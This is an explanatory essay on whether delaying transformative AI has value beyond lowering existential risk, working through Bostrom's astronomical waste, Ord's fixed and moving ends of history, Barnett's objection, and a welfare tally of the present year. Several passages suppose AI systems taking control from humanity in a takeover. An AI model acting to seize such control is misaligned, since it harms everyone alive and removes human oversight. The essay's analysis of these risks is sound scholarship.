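# Is extra time before transformative AI valuable in itself, or only because it lowers existential risk?

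## What does buying time mean, and how could it be valuable?

Buying time means making very powerful AI systems arrive later than they otherwise would. People who favour this mostly want to lower the chance of a catastrophe by giving researchers longer to make the systems safe and governments longer to decide how to regulate them. Even people who agree about the danger disagree about whether the extra time would be valuable for any other reason.

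In a 2023 online debate over a pause in AI research, one participant, who did not work on AI, suggested that if research into more capable systems stopped everywhere overnight, humanity would gain free extra time that was valuable in itself. Another participant replied that time before transformative AI has little value except through its effect on existential risk, for three reasons: life afterwards could be so much more abundant that a year of it far outweighs a year now (the astronomical waste argument), the present world may contain more suffering than happiness, and earlier AI might help against other threats to humanity. The first participant then admitted to having left out a central assumption, that transformative AI would do more harm than good in an unprepared world because of the existential risk, so the argument for extra time had become an argument about risk.

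### What a delay would delay

The term "transformative AI" goes back to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgement, so he added more concrete conditions. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that drives such a change. It would also qualify if, at about the cost of human labour, it could perform the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of its wages. Finally, it would qualify if a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, were the main driver of such a change.

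Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be a broader term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, or superintelligence, an intellect far beyond ours in nearly every domain, because AI could transform the world through a few fields while lacking many human abilities. Writers on delay use all three terms, and for questions of timing they can be treated as the same event.

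The arrival of transformative AI is not a sharply defined event. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions, calls it far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. The industrial revolution itself took decades. A single arrival date is therefore a simplification, though fairly harmless when the question is only whether the whole process comes a year sooner or later.

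Delay means a later arrival date for transformative AI, whether it comes from a pause, a slowdown or the late deployment of existing systems. The delay can differ in length from the measure that causes it. If computer chips keep improving while a pause holds back the training of new models, developers may catch up quickly once the pause ends, so a two-year pause might delay arrival by only one year.

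Delay also doesn't have to take away the AI that people already use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt under a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would restrict the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, but preserve access to current, safe applications. It would require heavy verification because the parties do not trust each other. People would live through the delay with roughly the technology they had when it began, which matters for judging what the extra time is worth. The halt has no fixed length and would last until development could proceed without the catastrophic risks that motivate it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

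### Whose lives count

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the probability of such an event. If AI systems permanently took control from humans and used it in ways that left almost nothing of value, that would be an existential catastrophe even if some people survived.

How bad such an event would be, and how much a delay matters, depends on which lives count. On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, including the welfare of people who would not otherwise have existed. On person-affecting views, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. For example, a couple might be deciding whether to have a child who would live happily, when the choice makes nobody else better or worse off. Having the child is better on the total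 view because it adds a good life, but it is not better on a simple person-affecting view, because staying childless would be worse for nobody. Curing a sick friend is an improvement on both views, since the friend exists and benefits.

The same disagreement arises in the debate about AI, but over billions of possible lives instead of one. An extinction event this century would be terrible on both views because it would kill everyone alive. The total view also counts the loss of every later generation, which could be vastly larger than everything else. Person-affecting views differ on which people count (only those alive now, or everyone who will actually live) and on whether coming into existence can benefit someone. These differences matter when a delay changes who is born.

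### A formula for the value of delay

Let T be the date on which transformative AI arrives. The expected value of the whole course of events is then

V(T) = A(T) + S(T) · F(T)

A is the value of the lives lived before T. S is the chance that humanity reaches T and comes through the change without an existential catastrophe, so the risk of nuclear war before T lowers S just as the risk of losing control over AI does. F is the value of what follows if no such catastrophe happens. The total view and person-affecting views can both use this formula, but they differ on what to count in A and especially in F.

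The product S · F resembles a model in recent work on the long-term future. MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) divides the ways of improving the future into Surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophe, and Flourishing, which means making the future better if humanity does avoid it. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) models the future's expected value as roughly the product of the two. In MacAskill's illustration, the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is only 10% as good as the best feasible one, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible value. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, and so would improving the quality of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5%. Extra time could in principle help with either factor.

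This two-factor model has no separate term for the years before AI arrives. We need such a term, A, to assess delay, because it counts the additional year itself.

Now suppose that T moves slightly later. By the product rule of calculus, V changes at the rate

A′ + S′F + SF′

where the prime marks the change for each year of delay. (For a delay of one whole year there is also a small leftover term, S′F′, which can usually be ignored.)

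A′ is the value of the extra year itself. If transformative AI arrives in 2036 instead of 2035, the world gets one more year of life before the change, with its friendships and discoveries but also its illnesses and animal suffering. A′ is negative if the bad in that year outweighs the good.

S′F is the risk effect, which is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value at stake. Much confusion comes from mixing up S and S′. A person can think the danger is very high and still doubt that waiting reduces it. The participant who gave the three reasons in the 2023 debate put the chance of doom from AI at around 40%, but found it "pretty unclear" whether extra time would help. A 40% risk makes it urgent to find something that lowers the risk, but delay may not do so.

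SF′ is the change in how good the later period is, weighted by the chance of reaching it. F′ combines two effects that usually work in opposite directions, so we can write it as F′ = p − c. The postponement cost, c, is what is lost because the period after transformative AI begins later. For instance, if advanced AI would bring new cures, some people who could have had them die during the wait. The size of c depends partly on whether the future loses a year altogether or starts and ends a year later. The preparation effect, p, is the gain in the quality of a surviving future because humanity had longer to get ready. Better rules for governing space, or for the rights of digital beings, might improve that future a great deal without making survival any more likely.

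One activity can raise more than one term. Research into how to give AI systems good values could prevent a takeover, which raises S, and could also make civilisation wiser in worlds where no takeover would have happened anyway, which raises F. An advocate who says that delay gives society "time to prepare" may mean either effect or both.

In an invented example, the unit is the value of one ordinary year, so A′ = 1. F is 1,000 units, S is 0.8, and a year of delay takes 5 units off F through postponement and adds 3 through preparation. At constant risk, the delay changes V by 1 + 0.8 × (3 − 5) = −0.6, a loss. If the delay also raises S by a tenth of a percentage point, from 0.8 to 0.801, the risk effect adds 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, and the loss becomes a gain of about 0.4. This reversal depends on F being large compared with the value of a single year, which is far more plausible when all future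 lives count than when only some do.

The rate of change describes a short delay but is a poor guide to a long one. Safety research and public deliberation presumably bring diminishing returns as a pause continues, so the first year could be worth having even if the thirtieth is not. Someone can therefore favour one more year without supporting an indefinite halt.

### Counting catastrophe as zero

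The formula assigns zero value to whatever happens after an existential catastrophe, which is a common simplification. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* describes failure to survive as anything that, in the near term, locks in a future of near-zero value, including extinction. Zero seems about right for extinction with no successors, but it is more doubtful for other catastrophes. Some critics of delay argue that AI systems that displaced humanity might have rich and valuable lives, and that an impartial view should count those lives.

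Let C be the value of the world after a catastrophe. The full expression is A + SF + (1 − S)C, and if C does not depend on the date, the risk effect becomes S′(F − C) instead of S′F, because a safer transition gains only the difference between the two futures. In the example above, a C of 500 would halve the risk effect to 0.5 and turn the gain of 0.4 into a loss of 0.1. A negative C would make risk reduction worth more. The main reason to worry about negative values is futures with astronomical amounts of suffering, but MacAskill places these under Flourishing, not Surviving, so F is an average over all futures without a near-zero outcome, some of which may be dreadful. Setting C to zero is a simple and reasonable default, but anyone who expects AI successors to flourish has reason to discount the risk effect.

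### Two worlds with the same risk

We can separate the value of time from the value of safety by comparing two worlds that face the same total existential risk, say 20%. Transformative AI arrives in 2035 in one world and in 2036 in the other. Which world is better?

Equal risk here means equal total risk. The later world spends an additional year exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, which are examples of state risk, the kind that accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. The danger of the passage to transformative AI is a transition risk, which is incurred once. S is the same in both worlds only if the additional year is free of state risk or the transition becomes just enough safer to offset it. Real policies are unlikely to achieve this balance exactly, but the comparison is still useful. If the later world is better, delay has some value even if it doesn't improve safety. If the later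 world is worse, delay is worthwhile only if it reduces risk enough to compensate.

With S fixed, the risk effect is zero and the value of delay is A′ + S(p − c). "Valuable in itself" could refer to this whole quantity or, more narrowly, to A′ alone, the good and bad in the extra year that people get to live. The two can differ in sign. In the numerical example, the year itself was worth +1, but delay at constant risk was worth −0.6, because the loss from postponement was larger than the combined gains from the year and the preparation. In that case, someone who calls another year of ordinary human life precious and someone who calls delay a waste could both be right.

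The reply in the 2023 debate involved all of these terms. The point about suffering concerns the sign of A′. The hope that earlier AI would protect humanity from other dangers concerns S′, so it doesn't apply to a comparison of two worlds stipulated to have equal risk, and its proponent gave it little weight anyway. The astronomical waste argument compares A′ with c. Its proponent would have given up every second of good human life in history for something like a minute a thousand years from now, if the risk were equal. That trade makes sense only if the later minute contains enormously more welfare and each minute of delay takes a minute from the future.

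## What is a year of delay worth if all future lives count?

On the total view, the value of delay depends mostly on F, the value of the future that follows transformative AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's astronomical waste argument starts with an estimate of how large F could be. He made the argument in a short paper about advanced technology in general, and one participant in the 2023 debate used it against the idea of free extra time. Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although the first half of his paper looks like a case for hurrying.

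### How many lives does a second of delay cost?

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the energy that stars pour into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people living good lives, so a delay in settling space has a cost even if nobody notices it. His argument has six premises:

1. With advanced technology, a very large population could live in the part of space that humanity can reach.
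2. Those people would have lives worth living.
3. Their welfare adds up. A good life counts for no less because many other people also have good lives, or because it comes later.
4. If humanity settles space a year later, a year's worth of those lives never happens.
5. If an existential catastrophe comes first, none of them happen.
6. The future could last for billions of years, while people today can speed up or slow down technology only by years or decades.

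The first four premises seem to call for speed, and the last two explain why Bostrom puts safety first.

His numbers cover only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, which he assumes contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If ten billion humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives about a century, every second of delay means more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

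Bostrom also considers people whose minds run on computers. He estimates that the resources around one star could power 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸, which raises the loss from delay to about 10²⁹ lives a second. This higher figure is relevant only if a computer simulation of a person can have experiences. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, as long as they are huge.

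Premises 2 and 3 are moral claims. Bostrom thinks the second assumes little, since most people consider today's lives worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably do at least as well. People who value friendship, character or beauty, and not only pleasure, can accept the third, provided that a significant part of what they value keeps adding up as the number of people grows.

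From the first four premises, it follows that settling the supercluster one second earlier would do as much good as creating ten trillion worthwhile lives, which hardly any charity could match. This also explains how a participant in the 2023 debate could prefer a minute of the future to all of human history. A minute of a full supercluster would contain about 10¹⁷ years of human life, whereas 100 billion people living for 70 years each would have had only 7 × 10¹² years between them. (The supercluster is many millions of light years across, though, so nobody could fill it within the thousand years that the participant had in mind.)

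### The exchange rate between risk and delay

A delay loses only a little of the future that an existential catastrophe would lose entirely. Bostrom concludes that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Speed would be the priority if humanity were certain to settle space eventually.

He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that civilisation lasts for L years after transformative AI and that each of those years has the same value, v. Then

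F = v × L

If delay removes a year from the start of the future and the end date stays the same, the postponement cost c is one year's value, F/L. Suppose L is a billion years, which is low given that galaxies last for billions. One percentage point of risk is then worth 1% of F, or 10 million years of v. It would be worth more if the future were longer.

Turning this around, a year of delay costs about a billionth of F. It therefore pays on the total view if it raises the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe by about one part in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points. (Strictly, the required rise is S/L, which is slightly lower because postponement costs nothing in worlds that a catastrophe would have ended anyway.)

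The number of people cancels out of this calculation. If the supercluster could hold a thousand times fewer people than Bostrom thinks, a year of delay would forfeit a thousand times fewer lives, and so would a catastrophe. The reduction in existential risk needed to justify a year's delay depends on how long the future lasts, so it is much less speculative than the population estimates. The calculation does assume that delaying AI by a year delays space settlement by a year. If people with advanced AI would deliberate for a century before launching anything, an extra year before AI might not postpone settlement at all.

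With Bostrom's biological population and a billion-year future, the quantities compare as follows.

| Quantity | Years of human life |
|---|---|
| The extra year itself, lived by 8 billion people | 8 × 10⁹ |
| Postponing the future by a year | 10²³ |
| Cutting existential risk by 0.1 percentage points | 10²⁹ |
| The whole future after transformative AI | 10³² |

On these numbers, a year of delay is a net loss if it doesn't change existential risk or improve preparation. The loss from postponing future lives is more than ten trillion times the value of the extra year, however pleasant that year is. But reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a million times that loss. Both the value of the extra year and the loss from postponement are negligible compared with any change in risk large enough to estimate.

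The extra year would be small compared with the future even without space settlement. If Earth's population stayed at 8 billion for a billion years after transformative AI, that future would contain a billion times as many years of life as the extra year.

Bostrom writes that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing. That's slightly exaggerated, since an effect smaller than one part in a billion wouldn't outweigh a year's delay. More importantly, the argument supports delay only if delay makes the world safer. If an additional year raised existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps by leaving humanity exposed to other dangers for longer, the loss would be as large as the gain in the table. Someone who accepts all six premises still has to find out whether delay raises or lowers the risk.

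According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers often use that phrase for what humanity would lose by going extinct, although Bostrom was writing about the loss from delay. The entry suggests calling the loss from failure "astronomical stakes". A person can think the stakes are astronomical and still consider the waste from a year's delay trivial.

### Galaxies slipping out of reach

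Delay also causes a permanent loss, even if humanity's history would end later by the same amount. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything, even light, to reach them from Earth. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated how quickly this happens.

Humanity could still affect galaxies within 16.5 billion light years, and Ord estimates there are about 20 billion of them. The radius of this region shrinks by about one light year each year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses about 3 divided by 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or roughly one part in 5 billion. This is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second.

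Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that the decision whether to rush should depend on the share of reachable galaxies lost to delay, not the absolute number. A million years of delay would lose about 0.02% of them, and it would take about 50 million years to lose 1%. A billion years would lose about 20%, so the loss does eventually become large.

Counting only the galaxies lost to delay, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years. For a billion-year future, the lost galaxies add about a fifth to the loss from postponement. If civilisation could last for more than 5 billion years, the lost galaxies would be the larger loss, because one missing year is a smaller share of a longer future, while the share of galaxies lost per year of delay stays the same. Ord adds that a year of delay would also be worthwhile if it improved what civilisation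 achieves in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion, so the gain need not come from safety.

The relative loss is similar for spacecraft travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light. A civilisation that never left the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours, would lose nothing.

Ord's calculation also assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025), based on a survey of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, casts some doubt on this. Combined with other data, its measurements favour dark energy that changes over time, at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma depending on which supernovae the analysis includes. That is below the 5 sigma physicists usually require to claim a discovery. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there would be no fixed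 limit on the galaxies we could reach, and this loss from delay might disappear. If dark energy instead grew strong enough, it could tear all matter apart at some finite date, and each year of delay would take up a larger share of the time civilisation has left.

Ord also gives a reason to think Bostrom overestimated the waste. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight. If a civilisation could extract energy from matter in other ways, for instance by dropping it into black holes, the starlight lost during a year of delay would be an insignificant share of the available energy, and premise 4 would be too strong.

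### Would an AI takeover empty the universe?

Bostrom's comparison works best for a catastrophe that leaves no intelligent life behind. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, accepts it for a giant asteroid but not for AI. AI systems capable of destroying humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today but would not leave the universe empty. We would then have to weigh the danger to those people against the lives that faster medical progress could save.

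One reply is that the AI successors might not be conscious, in which case a universe full of their machines could contain no welfare. Barnett thinks this reply gives biological brains a special status without justification. He has a point against anyone who relies on Bostrom's larger population figure, because that figure depends on minds being able to run on computers. However, a detailed simulation of a human brain would copy the processes behind human experience, and an AI that plans and invents need not work in the same way. Someone can therefore believe that simulated people would be conscious and still doubt that the AI successors would be.

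Even if AIs were conscious, a few of them could spend the resources of whole galaxies on some project that creates almost no welfare. In a comment on Barnett's post, Charlie Guthmann suspected, with very little confidence, that a single AI that wiped out humanity would turn resources into welfare less efficiently than he would want.

In the formula, Barnett's objection raises C, the value of the world after a catastrophe. Preventing a takeover gains F − C instead of F. Suppose that C is a fraction r of F and that S is close to 1. The cut in risk that justifies a year of delay is then about

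1 / (1 − r) parts in a billion

If an AI civilisation would be half as good as the alternative, the risk reduction needed to justify a year of delay doubles to two parts in a billion. If it would be 99% as good, the required reduction is one part in 10 million. The required reduction reaches 0.1 percentage points only if the AI civilisation would be 99.9999% as good.

The objection therefore has little practical effect unless the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value. If they were equal, preventing a takeover would do nothing for the far future in expectation, and the exchange rate would no longer hold. But having no idea which future would be better is a poor reason to think they are equal to within one part in a million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the successors would feel nothing, and that otherwise their future would be as good as ours. A tenth of the stakes then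 remains, and the threshold rises only to one part in 100 million. Only a comparable chance that the successors would do much better than humans could cancel this. And if the AI future were better on average, the total view would count a takeover as a long-run improvement, which few people on either side of this debate accept.

### Can anyone predict effects over billions of years?

Barnett also doubts that anyone can know what a delay would do to the far future. Experts disagree about the effects of a housing policy over 20 or 30 years, and hardly anyone would accept a ruinous war today because of its calculated benefits over the next billion years. He thinks advocates of delay need to show that its effects would be permanent and predictable. If AI systems will end up running the world anyway, a delay might only postpone the handover.

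For extinction without successors, this demand is easier to meet than it looks, because an extinct species stays extinct. We need to forecast whether humanity survives the next few decades, not a billion years of history, and we need some reason to think that its future would be good on average. Guthmann made a similar point when he said he could guess that the animals in an unfamiliar rainforest eat and drink, even though he couldn't name the species.

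Takeover is a harder case. Suppose safety research prevents a takeover in 2035, but AI systems with equally alien goals gain control in 2300 anyway. The research would have extended human control by 265 years but perhaps made no lasting difference.

A year of delay needs to reduce risk by less if the effects of preventing a catastrophe might last than if they will certainly fade. If there's only a one in a thousand chance that preventing a catastrophe changes the far future, the expected stakes fall a thousandfold, and a year of delay has to cut risk by about one part in a million to be worthwhile. That's still tiny, although some people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by an enormous value. If every effect were certain to disappear within 1,000 years, the threshold would rise to about 0.1 percentage points. With a limit of 100 years, it would be about one percentage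 point, and the lives of people alive now would form a large part of the total value at stake.

Unpredictability also weakens the argument for haste. Anyone who refuses to count effects a billion years away can't count the lives lost by settling the supercluster late. Barnett is consistent about this, since he bases his case for speed on benefits to people alive today. He would accept a delay that reduced the risk enough, but he doubts that delay would reduce it much, because he thinks technologies become safe mainly through use.

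F may not be positive. Guthmann pointed out that nobody knows whether a humanity that spread through space would create more good than bad. If the expected value were zero, survival would have no value beyond the near future, and if it were negative, delay would be a gain and a higher chance of survival would be a loss. Bostrom's second premise rules out both cases, so the exchange rate depends on the expectation that future lives will be good on balance.

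### Does future welfare count for less?

Economists often discount future benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. If we discount welfare itself at a constant yearly rate, d, starting the whole future a year later reduces its value by about d, so a year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts risk by roughly the same amount. At a rate of 1%, each year of delay must cut risk by about one percentage point, which is ten million times Bostrom's threshold. At 0.1%, it must cut risk by about a tenth of a percentage point.

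A constant discount rate gives strange results over long periods. At 1% a year, all 10³⁸ digital people in Bostrom's supercluster would together count for less than one person today if they lived 10,000 years from now. Bostrom says utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods, though he suspects that the possibility of infinitely many future people may force them to compromise. He also claims that some discounting would leave his conclusion intact. A constant 1% would not, because it makes distant galaxies irrelevant, but his claim is true of a very low rate, such as one part in a million a year, or one that falls towards zero over time.

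A better reason to give later years less weight is that civilisation may not last that long. If something unrelated to AI had a 0.1% chance of ending it every year, the expected future would last only about 1,000 years, and the threshold would again be about a tenth of a percentage point. But that danger might fall over time. Ord argues that independent settlements on many worlds would make a civilisation much more robust to disasters. Even a 1% chance that the yearly danger falls low enough for civilisation to last a billion years would make the expected future about 10 million years long, and a year of delay would then need to cut risk by only about one part in 10 million.

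## Does a year of delay lengthen human history?

Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that humanity's future ends on the same date whether it starts early or late, so a year of delay makes it a year shorter. That makes sense if the stars determine the end date. But if civilisation eventually destroys itself with its own technology, a later start could also mean a later end, and the year wouldn't be lost. Ord raised this problem in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought about speeding up progress in general, but the argument also applies to delay.

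### The future as an area under a curve

Ord's book chapter *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory* graphs the value of humanity at each moment against time. For a classical utilitarian, this value would be all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering. The total value of the future is the area under the curve from now until humanity ends.

This requires that value can be added up and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. The total view and some person-affecting views meet both conditions, but a view based on the average welfare of everyone who will ever live does not. Ord also gives a year in the distant future the same weight as a year today.

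If all progress is advanced by a year, humanity skips a year at today's level and reaches every later level a year sooner. If the date when history ends is fixed (an "exogenous" end, in Ord's terms), humanity gets an additional year at its final level, which could be much better than today's. If the end moves with progress (an "endogenous" end), it also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year at today's level without gaining one later. The Forethought essay compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

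A delay shifts the curve to the right. This leaves a gap before the postponed future begins, which Ord fills with a year at today's level. Each year of delay then changes the total by

- v₀ − v₁ with a fixed end
- v₀ with a moving end

where v₀ is the value of a year now and v₁ is the value of humanity's final year. In the terms of the earlier formula, the year itself (A′) is worth v₀ in both cases, while the postponement cost (c) is v₁ with a fixed end and zero with a moving one.

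The length of the future doesn't appear in either expression. If the end date is fixed, a year of delay removes one final year, whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. If civilisation would be fading by then, that year might not be worth much. According to Ord, Bostrom had a slightly different case in mind, in which a head start lasts while civilisation grows to its full size but doesn't affect the long decline as the stars burn out. A year of delay would then remove a year at the peak.

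### A future worth 460

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has ten years left before transformative AI, each worth 1 unit of value, and ninety years afterwards, each worth 5. Delaying AI by a year has the following effects.

| | Years before AI (worth 1 each) | Years after AI (worth 5 each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 90 | 460 |
| One-year delay, fixed end | 11 | 89 | 456 |
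| One-year delay, moving end | 11 | 90 | 461 |

The delay loses 4 if the end is fixed and gains 1 if it moves, so it is worthwhile in expectation only if the chance that the end moves is above 80%. In general, that chance has to exceed 1 − v₀/v₁. Ord gives an equivalent figure for advancing progress, which breaks even at a 10% chance of a fixed end if the final years are ten times as good as present ones. He thinks this is a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

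On the total view, the required chance could be nearly 100%. If the final year were like a year of Bostrom's full supercluster, delay at constant risk would have a positive expected value only if the chance of a fixed end were below roughly one in 12 trillion, and nobody can be that confident about what will eventually end civilisation.

Even if the end of human history moves back with the delay, each year of delay puts about one in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach. For a civilisation that would have settled all of them, delay would be a gain only if the entire future were worth less than about 5 billion present-day years, which seems far too low for billions of galaxies. A moving end therefore supports delay mainly if later years will be only modestly better than ours.

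### Which endings would move?

The Forethought essay classes the sun burning out, asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions as fixed ends. Its moving ends are a build-up of bureaucracy or decadence, running out of resources too early, and catastrophes we cause, such as nuclear war. Ord finds both kinds very plausible and doesn't try to settle which is more likely.

His classification assumes that science, technology, the economy, population and moral norms all shift together. Delaying AI holds back only one part of this, so some of the ends he classifies as moving might not move.

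| Possible end | If all progress comes a year later | If only AI comes a year later |
|---|---|---|
| The sun burns out | Fixed | Fixed |
| Asteroid or supervolcano | Fixed | Fixed |
| Nuclear war with existing weapons | Moving | Mostly fixed |
| Resources run out | Moving | Moving if the economy after AI is what exhausts them |
| Decadence or bureaucracy | Moving | Moving if it develops after AI |
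| A weapon that AI helps to invent | Moving | Moving |

Nuclear war shows the difference most clearly. The weapons already exist, so delaying AI from 2035 to 2036 wouldn't obviously postpone a war from 2060 to 2061.

Ord suggests that better models would allow the end of history to be partly fixed and partly moving, which seems the most realistic assumption for AI. Suppose a year of delay postpones the end by some fraction of a year, m. The change in value is then v₀ − (1 − m)v₁. In the example, delay breaks even when m is 0.8, which means each year of delay postpones the end by nearly ten months.

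Instead of extinction, the end could be a global totalitarian regime, which Ord points out could permanently reduce the quality of life to below today's level. In that case, the value of a delay depends on whether it would also postpone the start of the regime.

### If AI is the end

The 2023 debate also covered the extreme case in which transformative AI kills everyone whenever it arrives. Delaying AI would then delay extinction by the same amount, without postponing a better future. In the example, history would consist of only the first ten years, and a one-year delay would raise its value from 10 to 11. Each year of delay would be pure gain for everyone who lived it, as long as the year was good for them, even if the delay did nothing to make AI safer.

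Most people who fear AI are not certain of catastrophe, though. Suppose the risk is 40%, the estimate of one participant in the debate, and waiting doesn't change it. With a fixed end, a year of delay in the example gains 1 for certain and has a 60% chance of losing 5, for an expected net loss of 2. The risk would have to exceed 80% for the delay to be worthwhile. If we're also unsure whether a surviving civilisation would have a moving end, the chance of a moving end needed to justify delay falls from 80% to about 67% when the risk is 40%.

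A high risk of catastrophe makes extra time more valuable in itself, because the delay is less likely to postpone a better future. This assumes that nothing of value follows the catastrophe. If AI successors would live well, postponing their lives could also be a loss.

### What the simple shift leaves out

Delaying AI by a year can add a year of risk. Ord notes that advancing progress might let humanity avoid the risk of the skipped year, which could make speed worthwhile even with a moving end. In the example, 450 units of value are still to come after AI arrives, so an additional 0.22% chance of catastrophe during the wait would cancel the gain of 1 unit. The extra year also has to be good on balance, since with a moving end it is all that delay adds.

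Ord thinks economists have overlooked the moving end partly because progress often continues forever in their models. Shifting an infinite curve to the left always reveals more of the curve, so skipping a year never results in a loss. Many models also discount future welfare, which hides what happens at the end. In the example, a discount rate of 1% a year would make delay a loss even with a moving end. The additional year would add about 0.9 in value, but waiting longer for the next ninety would subtract about 2.7. Ord finds it troubling to defend progress on these grounds, because the case then depends on caring less about the people who live last.

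A one-off delay also differs from permanently slower progress. Suppose humanity spent 1% more time at every level. With a moving end, the total in the example would rise from 460 to 464.6, and this gain would grow with the length of the future. With a fixed end, the total would fall to 459.6. A temporary pause followed by progress at the normal pace would not produce the larger gain.

The argument also doesn't support stopping forever. Ord compares reaching the same future sooner with reaching it later, and he says progress may still be better than stasis even if it eventually brings about humanity's end. In the example, if AI never arrived and history still lasted a hundred years, the total would be only 100.

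### Do futures with a fixed end matter more?

One objection to Ord is that a one-year shift can't still make a difference thousands of years later. He replied that life in the year 3000 will depend mainly on how far civilisation has developed, and hardly at all on the date. The shift can persist even if history is full of accidents, provided that what happens after AI arrives depends on the state of the world at that point and not on the date.

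For AI, though, a delay might well be temporary. If developers catch up after a pause, civilisation could return to its original path while life is only slightly better than it was before AI. Under Ord's formula for temporary shifts, each year of delay then loses only that slight improvement, and it no longer matters whether the end of human history is fixed or moves with the delay.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, accepts his two models but still favours speed. It argues that futures with a fixed end should contain more value than those in which civilisation destroys itself. A civilisation that destroys itself ends before any fixed deadline, has probably been badly governed, and has probably not spread far through space, because a widely scattered one would be hard to destroy. If both kinds of future are equally likely and we have equal influence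 over them, we should do what works best in the more valuable kind, which is to speed up. The post adds that some technologies reduce risk, and cites a growth model in which faster progress can make humanity safer.

This reply relies partly on the wrong quantity. In Ord's framework, the value of a one-year shift doesn't depend on the total value of the future, so it doesn't matter that futures with a fixed end last longer. But those futures might also reach a higher level of value per year, which does count in favour of speed. A civilisation spread across many star systems would be hard for any single disaster to end, and its final year could be enormously valuable.

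*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* also describes how its argument could fail. If moving ends were 15 times as likely as fixed ones, and futures with a fixed end were only 10 times as valuable, slowing down would be better. Ord's formula gives the same result if we take the tenfold difference to mean that the final year is worth 10 times as much as a present one. A year of delay would then lose nine present years' worth of value if the end is fixed and gain one if it moves, so delay is better whenever a moving end is more than 9 times as likely as a fixed one.

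## Is another year of the present world good in itself?

If a delay also moves back the end of human history, whether it is good in itself depends on whether another year like the present is good. In the numerical examples so far, such a year was worth 1 unit, but one participant in the 2023 debate thought its value might be negative because of factory farming and the suffering of wild animals.

### A welfare account of one year

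A little over 8 billion people are alive. In the best-known survey of how people's lives are going, respondents rate their own on an imagined ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best. More than 100,000 people in 130 countries typically take part each year, according to Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction*. Finland had the highest national average in 2026, at 7.764, according to Workplace Insight's *Finland is yet again the world’s happiest country. UK and Canada slide* (2026). The website Mappr lists Afghanistan last, at 1.446, and Sierra Leone next lowest, at 3.251.

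We can't tell from these scores whether a life is worth living, because the ladder doesn't mark a neutral point, where life is neither good nor bad. The average life is worth living in every country except Afghanistan if that point is 2, but falls short in dozens of countries if it is 5. Roughly 800 million people live in extreme poverty, on less than about $3 a day, but a poor person's life can still be good on balance. Most people want to go on living, which is some evidence that the neutral point is low. If we therefore count an average year of human life as 1 unit, a year for all of humanity is worth 8 billion units.

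Counting animals could change whether another year of the present world is good or bad overall. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, mostly chickens. A chicken raised for meat lives only about six weeks, so perhaps 30 billion farmed land animals are alive at any one time. This smaller number better measures how much animal experience a year contains.

To compare animals with people, we need an estimate of each animal's welfare range, which is the gap between the best and worst states it can experience, as a fraction of the human gap. We also need to know how bad its life is within that range. Suppose that a typical farmed animal's life is as bad on its own scale as an average human life is good on ours. If r is the welfare range, the year is worth

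8 − 30r billion units

which is zero when r is about 0.27. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has put a chicken's welfare range at about a third of a human's, though with enormous uncertainty. Using a third for all farmed land animals makes the total about −2 billion.

Fish farms hold very roughly another 100 billion animals. If their lives are equally bad, they would subtract 5 billion more, even with a welfare range only a twentieth of a human's.

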